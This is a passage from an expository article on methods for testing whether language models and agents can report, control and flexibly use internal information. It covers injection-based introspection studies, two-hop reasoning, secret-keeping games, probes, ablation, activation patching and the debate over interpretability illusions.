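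- They replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word. This improved naming more than detection, by up to 17.7 percentage points against 11.4 in Qwen.
- They stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Detection rates hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured when the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

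Lindsey had already conceded part of this when he wrote that the interesting result was that the model noticed an injection at all, and that its talking about the concept afterwards was unsurprising. But his experiments include better evidence that models can identify an injected concept. In one, he injected a concept only while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to copy the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models he tested did both tasks well above chance. The injection had ended before the answer began, so it could not have been pushing the word directly into the output.

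Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of an injection can persist in a model's stored activations without the model recognising them. This is a serious objection to a claim about self-monitoring, but it matters less for availability, since a process can use information without identifying its source. Still, a greater tendency to say a word is only weak evidence that the model could reason with it.

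Lederman and Mahowald's other main criticism is that the injection itself might bias the models towards answering yes. The lack of false detections in trials without an injection cannot rule this out. They therefore kept the injection and changed the question. At many layers, the models claimed that someone had injected a thought into a different model about as often as they claimed it of themselves. In one setting, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

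They reply that at some layers the model reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect. They also found that when the models denied an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" had often risen sharply in the middle layers and then fallen in later layers. On the control questions, injection lowered this ratio.

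Researchers disagree about how much the wording matters. Lederman and Mahowald describe the test as highly sensitive to the prompt, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across diverse prompts. They found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant. Direct training can also produce the behaviour. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only seven billion parameters learned to report brief injections and correctly identified "volcano", a concept it had not encountered in that training. A failed detection may therefore depend more on what a model has learned to report than on what it represents.

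### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Other researchers have tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can, without changing its activations. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately. They took this as evidence that it had privileged access, meaning access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks.

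Siyuan Song and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2025. They found that the more similar two models are, the better they predict each other. A model should therefore predict itself best even without introspection, and they found no self-prediction advantage beyond what similarity explains. They also proposed a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation.

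In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey interprets these results as showing that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions. He argues that this does not show awareness of their own processing, since a model could simulate the situation and see what it would do. He prefers to call this self-modelling.

Some other experiments are harder to explain by similarity. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report these weights with some accuracy without seeing its own choices, and it could not have got them from human text or the prompt. But the weights are lasting facts about the model, and an agent's ability to describe its general preferences shows little about whether its supervisor has the traveller's city available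 during a particular job.

### One fact in two formats

A model can also hold two copies of a fact and use only one of them to answer a direct question. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied this mainly in Qwen3-32B, using lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The tokens describing Bob carried information about both Bob and Alice, the character before him, in largely unrelated directions in the activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, could therefore decode that Alice was tall from both her own tokens and Bob's.

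To find out which copy the model used, the researchers gave it a list in which Alice was funny and replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version in which she was tall. They then asked the model whether the list contained a tall character. Replacing the activations on Alice's tokens changed the answer to yes, while replacing those on Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character.

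The copy on Bob's tokens could still influence what the model said about how two characters were related, although the model did not use it to state the fact itself. Changing that copy shifted the model's answer when the question was who came after Alice. In another experiment, the researchers edited the copy so that Alice's trait was the opposite of Bob's, and the model became more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits.

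This arrangement can cause mistakes when a sentence involves the same word in two relationships. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the open models often misidentified who prepared what. Most models did almost perfectly when each relationship had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the difficult version well, so the limitation may not apply to more capable models.

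A correct report shows that an agent can use some copy of the information to answer the question asked. The answer may have come from a different copy than the one an observer has decoded, and other processes may not use the copy that produced the answer.

### Designing a report test

For a report to be good evidence that a model can read one of its internal states, the content of that state should be absent from the visible text, including the model's own earlier messages. Otherwise the model could infer or recompute the content from that text. The experimenter must also change the state and see whether the answer changes with it, ideally ending the intervention before the answer begins. The experimenter must also correct for guessing, because models give some answers often regardless of the state.

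Suppose a model is asked to choose a French city silently, write a paragraph about something else, and then name the city. A sensible answer is weak evidence that the model chose a city before writing, since it might have chosen only when it had to answer. So the experimenter sets the model's internal representation of the chosen city to either Nantes or Paris while it writes the paragraph. The results below are invented and assume 100 runs for each city.

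| City in the internal state | Answers "Nantes" | Answers "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nantes | 30 | 66 |
| Paris | 4 | 70 |

When the state holds Paris, the model answers "Paris" in 70% of runs, but it also gives that answer in 66% of runs when the state holds Nantes. Changing the state from Nantes to Paris therefore raises the rate of "Paris" answers by only 4 percentage points. The model names Nantes correctly in only 30% of runs, but the state changes the rate of "Nantes" answers by 26 points. Testing only Paris would show a high success rate but provide almost no evidence of access.

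Even the result for Nantes could reflect a lingering tendency to produce the word. Asking which river runs through the chosen city would help, because the model would then have to combine the city with another fact it has stored.

### When an agent cannot report what it uses

When a model fails to report some content, this shows that the content did not reach its answer to that question in that run. The content may still guide other behaviour. In one of Lindsey's trials, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the text even though the model denied detecting it.

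Training can also make a model unwilling to report. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. An engineer who saw only the reluctant version might conclude that the model could not access the information, when the model had learned not to discuss it.

In an agent, the content may be in a different component from the one that answers, as in the run where only the flight subagent had read the note about Lyon. Changing the city in the note can still reveal how the note affects what the agent does.

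## Behavioural tests of control and flexible use

An agent can report information without using it in other ways, and vice versa, so a test of availability has to examine more than reports. Behavioural tests do this using only inputs and outputs, so they work even on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

In all of these tests, the experimenter gives the agent a piece of information, then sets a task that needs it for a purpose the agent had no chance to prepare for. The agent has to respond without writing anything to itself first. If it begins with "The traveller lives in Lyon, so I should avoid Lyon", it has made a new copy of the information, and the rest of its answer may depend only on that copy.

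In a 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache propose testing Claude with four experimental designs from research on people. Anthropic's researchers have tried versions of three. The fourth, the local-global test, was still a proposal when the commentary appeared.

### Avoiding a word on purpose

The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced inclusion and exclusion instructions in 1991 to separate automatic from intentional uses of memory. In a typical version, people see the word "table" and later have to complete the stem "tab". Under the inclusion instruction, they complete it with the word they saw. Under the exclusion instruction, they may use any word except that one. Having seen "table" makes it come to mind more easily in both cases, but people can leave it out on purpose only if they know that it was the word they saw. Jacoby's measure of control is a subtraction:

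control = rate of producing the word under inclusion − rate of producing it under exclusion

Anthropic's researchers adapted this test for Claude using passages that imply a concept without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They then told Claude either to name the implied country or to name a different one. If "France" is available for control, Claude should name it when asked and avoid it when told to. If the passage only makes "France" a more likely output, the word should keep appearing under both instructions. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the concept from the early layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the country about five times as often.

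A trial with the travel agent could change the note about Lyon to "From her kitchen, the traveller can see the Rhône just before it meets the Saône", which implies the city without naming it. The email writer would have this line in its prompt and have to answer in one word. The inclusion question would ask for the traveller's home city, and the exclusion question for any large French city except her home. The rates below are invented.

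| State of the email writer | "Lyon" under inclusion | "Lyon" under exclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city is available | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| The city only comes to mind more easily | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The clue is missing from the prompt | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

If the email writer answers the exclusion question with "Lyon" even once, this is strong evidence that the city only comes to mind more easily and is not available, because the answer is 40 times as likely in that case as when the city is available. A single answer of another city, such as "Bordeaux", shows very little. An email writer with the city available avoids Lyon in 99% of runs, but one without the clue also avoids it in 88%, because there are many other cities to name. The experimenter therefore needs enough runs to establish that "Lyon" appears less often than the baseline of 12%. Using a city that the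 model often names even without the clue, such as Paris, would make the test more sensitive.

The main confound is that some models may be bad at following negative instructions. To check for this, the experimenter can ask for "any large French city except Lyon". If the model still answers "Lyon", its failure on the original question does not show whether it had worked out where the traveller lives.

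### Connecting two items across a gap

In classical conditioning, an animal or person learns that one stimulus predicts another, for example that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye. If the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, people can learn this without being aware of the connection. In trace conditioning, the tone ends a second or two before the puff. According to Dehaene and Naccache, learning then requires conscious access, because the brain has to keep information about the tone active until the puff arrives.

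Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of distractor words in between. If the first word is globally available, the model should still predict "river" after a long gap, whereas a model relying only on a local association should succeed when the two words are adjacent but fail as the gap grows. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired predictions across longer gaps but not between adjacent words.

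A transformer does not have to keep anything active during the gap, which confounds the test. Its attention heads can attend directly to "violin" when the model predicts the last word. Good performance over a long gap therefore shows that the model can retrieve and use the first word, but not that it kept the word active. The model could also copy the pairing from the example sequences in the prompt, which have no equivalent in the human test. A stricter version would teach the pairing and then require a new use of it, such as naming something found beside whatever "violin" predicts.

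### Noticing a pattern in the whole sequence

The local-global test, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses short sequences of sounds such as AAAAB. The B breaks the local pattern of repeated As. But if nearly every sequence is AAAAB, a listener who has grasped this global pattern expects the B and is surprised by AAAAA. Brains respond to local violations even in sleep and coma, whereas noticing a global violation depends on consciousness.

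With a language model, the experimenter can measure surprise directly from the probability the model gives to each item:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the item that appears)

Suppose the model has seen 20 sequences of AAAAB, followed by four more As. If the global pattern is available, the model might give B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1. A final B would then produce 0.15 bits of surprise, and a final A 3.3 bits. If the model can use only the local pattern, these values should be reversed.

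This test is probably too easy for language models in its original form. A model can predict the B by matching the last four items to an earlier stretch of text and copying what came next, which transformers do very well. The experimenter could use new words in each sequence, such as "dog dog dog dog cat" followed by "red red red red blue", so that only the abstract rule carries over. Even then, prediction is only one use of the rule, and the model should also be able to use it in another way, such as repairing a sequence that breaks it.

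### Doing two things at once

When people have to deal with two stimuli in quick succession, their perception of the second can be delayed by hundreds of milliseconds. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this to the limited capacity of the workspace. The equivalent test for a language model is to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. If the concept and the intermediate results of the arithmetic need the same limited resource, accuracy should be worse than when the model does either task alone. If a separate, automatic process handles one of them, accuracy should drop little or not at all. Claude's performance fell, but only moderately.

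A combined task also has a longer and more complicated prompt, which could reduce accuracy by itself. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of sums alone, 86% when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence about Lyon, and 78% when it must also remember Lyon for a later question. Only the eight-point drop from 86% to 78% can be attributed to remembering the city.

Of the four designs, this one is the least directly connected to availability. It tests for a bottleneck, and an artificial system could make a content available to many consumers without having one. A lack of interference would be evidence against a limited workspace like the brain's, but the model might still be able to use both contents freely.

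### Combining two facts without writing the steps

Many tasks require an agent to combine two facts. To answer "Who is the head of state of the country where Lena is a citizen?", a model must identify Lena's country, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated item that links the two facts the bridge. A model that can name Lena's country when asked may still be unable to use it to answer the two-hop question.

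Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first published as *The Two-Hop Curse*. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such chains of facts. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer the two-hop question immediately, they did no better than chance.

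The order of the layers does not seem to explain the chance-level accuracy. A model can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has identified Hay, so the first fact has to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. If the facts were spread over the layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%. Accuracy also stayed at chance when the researchers forced the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones.

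The same models combined facts at better than chance when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the claim that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked it who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, whereas a model that combined every pair of facts it could recall would have answered roughly 64%. No training document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself at least some of the time.

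Balesni and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning stores the bridge in a form that works as an answer but not as the starting point of another lookup. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested a similar idea on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new facts correctly at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that used a new fact as the bridge, compared with 51% to 54% of the same kind of question with facts they already had. When they got the new-fact questions wrong, they often gave an answer that fitted the person's old country, or named the new country instead of its head of state.

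Shi then trained the models so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of" a person produced the same internal state as reading the country's name. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the models' original knowledge. This is good evidence that the models already had the skill and lacked only a usable form of the fact. A correct report was also misleading here, because the fine-tuned models could state the new fact but usually could not reason with it.

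Other work suggests that success depends on how closely a question resembles the combinations a model has practised. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some also appeared in training texts that combined two facts. The best mixture of training texts gave 76% accuracy on new two-hop questions about these people, but accuracy was 1% or 2% for people whose facts had only appeared separately. The models seem to have learned associations for particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that models generalise reliably when the second hop follows the training distribution and fail when it does not.

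All this is less of a problem for an agent that reads its facts from a prompt. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed to combine facts stored in their weights but could combine facts in the prompt. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises. An agent that retrieves a dozen notes about different travellers may therefore combine facts less reliably than one that retrieves a single note.

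Shi's largest model had 14 billion parameters and Karmim's had fewer than one billion, so these experiments do not show how well the much larger models in current agents combine facts. Balesni and colleagues also compared frontier models on questions about real people and things, and found signs that the gap between answering immediately and answering with written steps shrinks as models grow. But they warn that the larger models may have memorised more of the answers.

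### Knowledge that works in one direction

Sometimes a model cannot use even a single fact flexibly. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. A model trained only on sentences like "Russ's spouse is Hay" might answer "Hay" when asked whom Russ married, but be unable to say whom Hay married. It has learned to produce "Hay" after "Russ", but not necessarily that the two are married.

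Balesni and colleagues cite reports of the reversal curse in models trained on natural text and in models trained or fine-tuned on synthetic facts. They ordered the facts in their own documents to avoid it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) extends a mathematical analysis of the curse to chains of facts. In its simplified setting, a model that learns A → B and B → C separately cannot infer C directly from A, but it can reach C by writing out B first.

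These reports date from 2023 and 2024 and may not describe newer models. The test is still useful because it takes only one extra question. After fine-tuning an agent on "Lyon is served by the airport LYS", an engineer can also ask it which city LYS serves.

### Choosing something silently

In the experiments so far, the content comes from outside the model. Another set of experiments asks a model to choose a number, word or object, keep it secret, and answer questions about it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked, in separate conversations, "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model really chooses one number and answers honestly, then exactly one of the ten questions deserves a yes in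 any given run. The probabilities of a yes must therefore add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the models answered no to every number, so their total was zero. A few had totals close to one, including a version of GPT-4o with 1.085, but this is weak evidence that it had chosen a number. A model that always answers yes to seven and no to everything else would score exactly one without choosing anything. The GPT-4o version answered yes to seven in about 60% of trials, and its total changed with the range, from 2.18 for three numbers to 0.08 for twenty.

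The same bias affects a second experiment, based on a magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers and follow a series of instructions for copying, moving and removing them, after which the one remaining number should match a number set aside earlier. Most models that answered without written reasoning succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials, although the largest Llama model succeeded in 26%. Among models that reason in writing first, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o4-mini in 36%. But a model that answers "seven" to both final questions also passes, and 68.5% of o4-mini's correct answers involved a seven. The newest models in this study date from April 2025.

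Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used a test that is harder to pass by luck. A model chose a secret word and responded to guesses at its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates that all fitted the clues. The model passed only if it confirmed the word it revealed in the first branch and rejected the other four. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness.

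Models that saw only the public conversation passed 2% to 12% of the Hangman games and 2% to 26% of the medical ones. Some rejected every candidate, while others confirmed several. Four existing memory systems mostly did no better, though one reached 50% on the medical task with one model. When the models could keep private notes between turns, the best combination of model and notes passed every Hangman game. The researchers measured these rates on open models with up to 235 billion parameters and also documented the failure in the commercial chat interfaces for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

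Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot both keep a secret that the conversation leaves undetermined and answer consistently about it. Suppose the visible letters fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The agent must say yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent's probability of saying yes is the same too.

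The proof shows that such an agent cannot answer correctly for every secret it might have chosen, but it does not rule out an agent that always chooses "jazz". Like a model that always thinks of seven, that agent could answer every question consistently from the public conversation alone.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. The text so far fixes the model's internal state, and randomness enters only when the software draws the next token. Suppose a model is told to choose a number, replies "DONE", and is then asked "What was your number?" If the answers vary across runs with identical text up to and including that question, the variation must have arisen when the model answered.

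This also affects studies that interpret a change of answer as a change of mind. Luo and colleagues branched a guessing game at different turns, asked the model for the secret in each branch, and found that its answers drifted. They concluded that the model's belief about the secret had changed. Shkolnikov replies that the extra turns and the question itself create a new internal state, so the answer shows only what the model favours at that point.

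A model may still settle on something in advance. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that within a single reply, a model's preference among the possible answers typically stabilises before the answer appears in the text, even if the answer is wrong. A model could also settle on a number while reading the instruction to choose one, and later steps could read that result through attention. But it would settle on the same number whenever the text was the same, so a better test would vary some irrelevant text at the start of the conversation. If the secret number differed between conversations but stayed the same across all branches of each one, a fixed favourite could not explain the result.

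### What behaviour alone cannot settle

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly from memory. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can answer correctly without knowing the year. They therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports evidence that such shortcuts are widespread in modern models, even without training on two-hop questions. Testing with invented facts avoids this problem, but the fine-tuning experiments show that it can also make a model look less capable than it is.

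Like memory, fixed connections built for the uses in a test would let an agent pass without the information being globally available. New tasks reduce this risk, but no finite set can eliminate it.

Behaviour also cannot show when a model worked something out. In the exclusion trial, the email writer might identify Lyon as it reads about the two rivers, or only when it has to avoid naming the city, and the answer would be the same. The timing matters because the model can use the city in earlier steps only if it has already identified it. Deleting the clue before the question does not reveal the timing, because the model then processes a prompt without the clue and loses everything it had computed from it. To keep those results while blocking access to the original sentence, an experimenter has to intervene on the activations.

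Failures are ambiguous too, because a model may have the information but lack the skill that the task requires. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o silently choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects on properties such as size, weight and hardness. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, which they took as evidence that it had no stable object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step, it still succeeded in only 21% of games, and adding the correct rankings of all the objects raised this to 27.5%. Most of the failures would therefore have happened even if GPT-4o had chosen an object and remembered it perfectly.

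Hangman has the advantage that private notes greatly improved the results, which suggests that most models knew how to play but weren't holding a secret word in mind without the notes. However, Qwen3 32B never passed more than 20% of the medical games, with or without notes. It tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, and Baldelli and colleagues suggest that its training to be open and helpful may be the cause.

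Every failed test therefore needs a comparison in which the engineer supplies the content at the moment of use. If the email writer ignores the traveller's home city and writes in English, the engineer can add "She lives in Lyon, so write in French" to the end of the prompt. An email in French would suggest that the city was not available when the model chose the language, or that the model had not inferred French from it. Adding only "She lives in Lyon" would help to distinguish these explanations. If the email is still in English after the full instruction, the model is probably failing to follow instructions, and the test provides no evidence about access.

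## Telling used information from information that is merely present

Behavioural tests cannot show which of a model's internal states produced an answer. Experimenters who can read and change those states have four main methods: probing, ablation, patching and transplants. A probe only observes the model, whereas the other three methods change something inside it and measure the effect on the output. Each method can rule out explanations that the previous one leaves open.

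### What a probe shows

Suppose someone trains a probe to predict each traveller's home city from the email writer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the city is decodable.

The probe may have computed part of the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. If a prompt mentions the Rhône and the Saône, the probe could learn that these rivers together indicate Lyon, even if the model never inferred the city.

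Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. They then calculated:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe of ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 overview of interpretability, likewise concludes that when selectivity is low, we cannot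 tell what the probe relied on.

Using control tasks assumes that activations don't help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite.

A control probe also has to be able to use the same shortcut as the real probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a particular hidden state would work. States from early in a chain of thought worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average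 of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. Each feed-forward network in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers at a token position and compresses them into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. This loses at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so nothing later in the model can respond to them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction among the lost dimensions that distinguished sentences by which of two names came first. A probe could have read the order of the names from this direction, but changing the activations along it had no effect on the output.

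### What ablation shows

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity and checks whether performance suffers. An experimenter can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with the activation from an unrelated input (resampling). If the email writer stops writing in French after the experimenter removes a direction that encodes the city, its choice of language depended on something in that direction.

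If removing the information changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. Suppose the traveller's city appears both in the notes and in the signature of an old email. The email writer might normally use the notes, but use the signature when the notes are missing. Models can compensate similarly inside their own networks. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which components normally inactive on a task took over when the researchers ablated another component.

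Ablation can also do too much damage. Removing a direction may remove several contents at once, and an activation of zero may never have occurred in training. The replacement can also introduce misleading information, as He and Wu found in their small networks with a shared workspace. On questions that did not require the workspace, zeroing or averaging its messages changed the number of correct answers by at most 17 per run, in either direction. Resampling, which substitutes messages from unrelated inputs, reduced the number by between 8 and 76. Someone who had used only resampling might have concluded that these questions needed the workspace.

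A clean result still shows only dependence. It cannot distinguish relay from recombination, because the task fails without the message in both cases.

### Patching one run into another

Patching replaces part of a model's state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An experimenter stores one component's activation during this run, then inserts it when the model is given "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. This is better evidence than an ablation, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce that specific answer.

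A component usually carries many contents at once, so an experimenter who wants to swap only one of them has to patch a smaller part of its activation. The usual choice is a single direction:

patched activation = recipient's activation + (donor's value − recipient's value) × direction

Here the recipient is the run under test, and the donor is the run that supplies the new value. Each value measures how far an activation extends along the direction, which has length one. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, described earlier, also changed chosen directions, which came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens for short.

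Researchers can also find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if the content had changed. But the model may not normally use the direction that DAS finds.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network. It takes a number *x*, computes the three hidden values *x*, 0 and *x*, and combines them:

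output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = *x*

Nothing reads the first value. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5. Patching the third value changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. If the experimenter instead patches along the diagonal between the first and second values, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1), because the two runs' first values differ and so the runs differ along this diagonal. The output is again 5, but only because the patch made the second value nonzero, which never happens in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

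They then looked for it in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". To answer "Mary", the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second, and later attention heads use this information to avoid that name. Patching in this information from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model favor "John". In the table, a shift of 100% means the model on average favors neither name.

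| Part that the patch replaced | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward network at layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

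Patching the whole feed-forward network slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it moved the model almost halfway to the wrong answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. They concluded that the patch had activated a normally dormant pathway. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine and argue that patches there are less prone to this illusion.

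Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group includes developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because they consider a method that changes only 4.2% of answers to have found nothing. A large shift in the model's preference can leave its behaviour unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference shifts by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

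Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the tiny network. They take the direction of the third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the input, and remove the part that cannot affect the output. Patching along the rest gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction. However, this calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 when treated this way, so the rescaled test accepts both directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden values exchanges their roles. They note that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

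Makelov and colleagues also report the illusion in experiments on factual recall, but Wu and colleagues' criticism of these is more damaging. The directions were trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others, so such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general check that compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state involves no training, so its effect must come from what the network computed. The paper proves that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, a shift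 of 46.7% from one direction and −8% from the whole network would imply a shift of about −55% from everything else.

Such excesses are common. In a movie-review task, patching one learned direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger learned effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses a direction, but an excess does not prove the direction irrelevant. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, by about 17 points.

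### Did the receiver compute the answer or pass it on?

Even a successful whole-state patch may not show which part of a system caused the effect. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, a November 2026 preprint by He and Wu, addresses this by examining what one module does with a message from another. It replaces the message with one chosen so that each possible explanation predicts a different answer.

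In one example, one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. The question is "Where is the football?" In the recipient's world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenter runs the modules on the recipient's world but replaces the first module's message with the one it sent in the donor's world.

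| What the second module does | How it arrives at its answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Jeff has the football, and he is in the room | Room |
| Relays an answer | The first module has already worked out the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Recombines the message with its own knowledge | The message names Bill, and its own memory places him in the hospital | Hospital |

"Hospital" is the hybrid answer, because it combines the donor's fact about the football with the recipient's fact about Bill. A standard patch would change only who holds the football and leave Bill in the hospital in both worlds. Relay and recombination would then both predict "hospital", so the experiment could not distinguish them.

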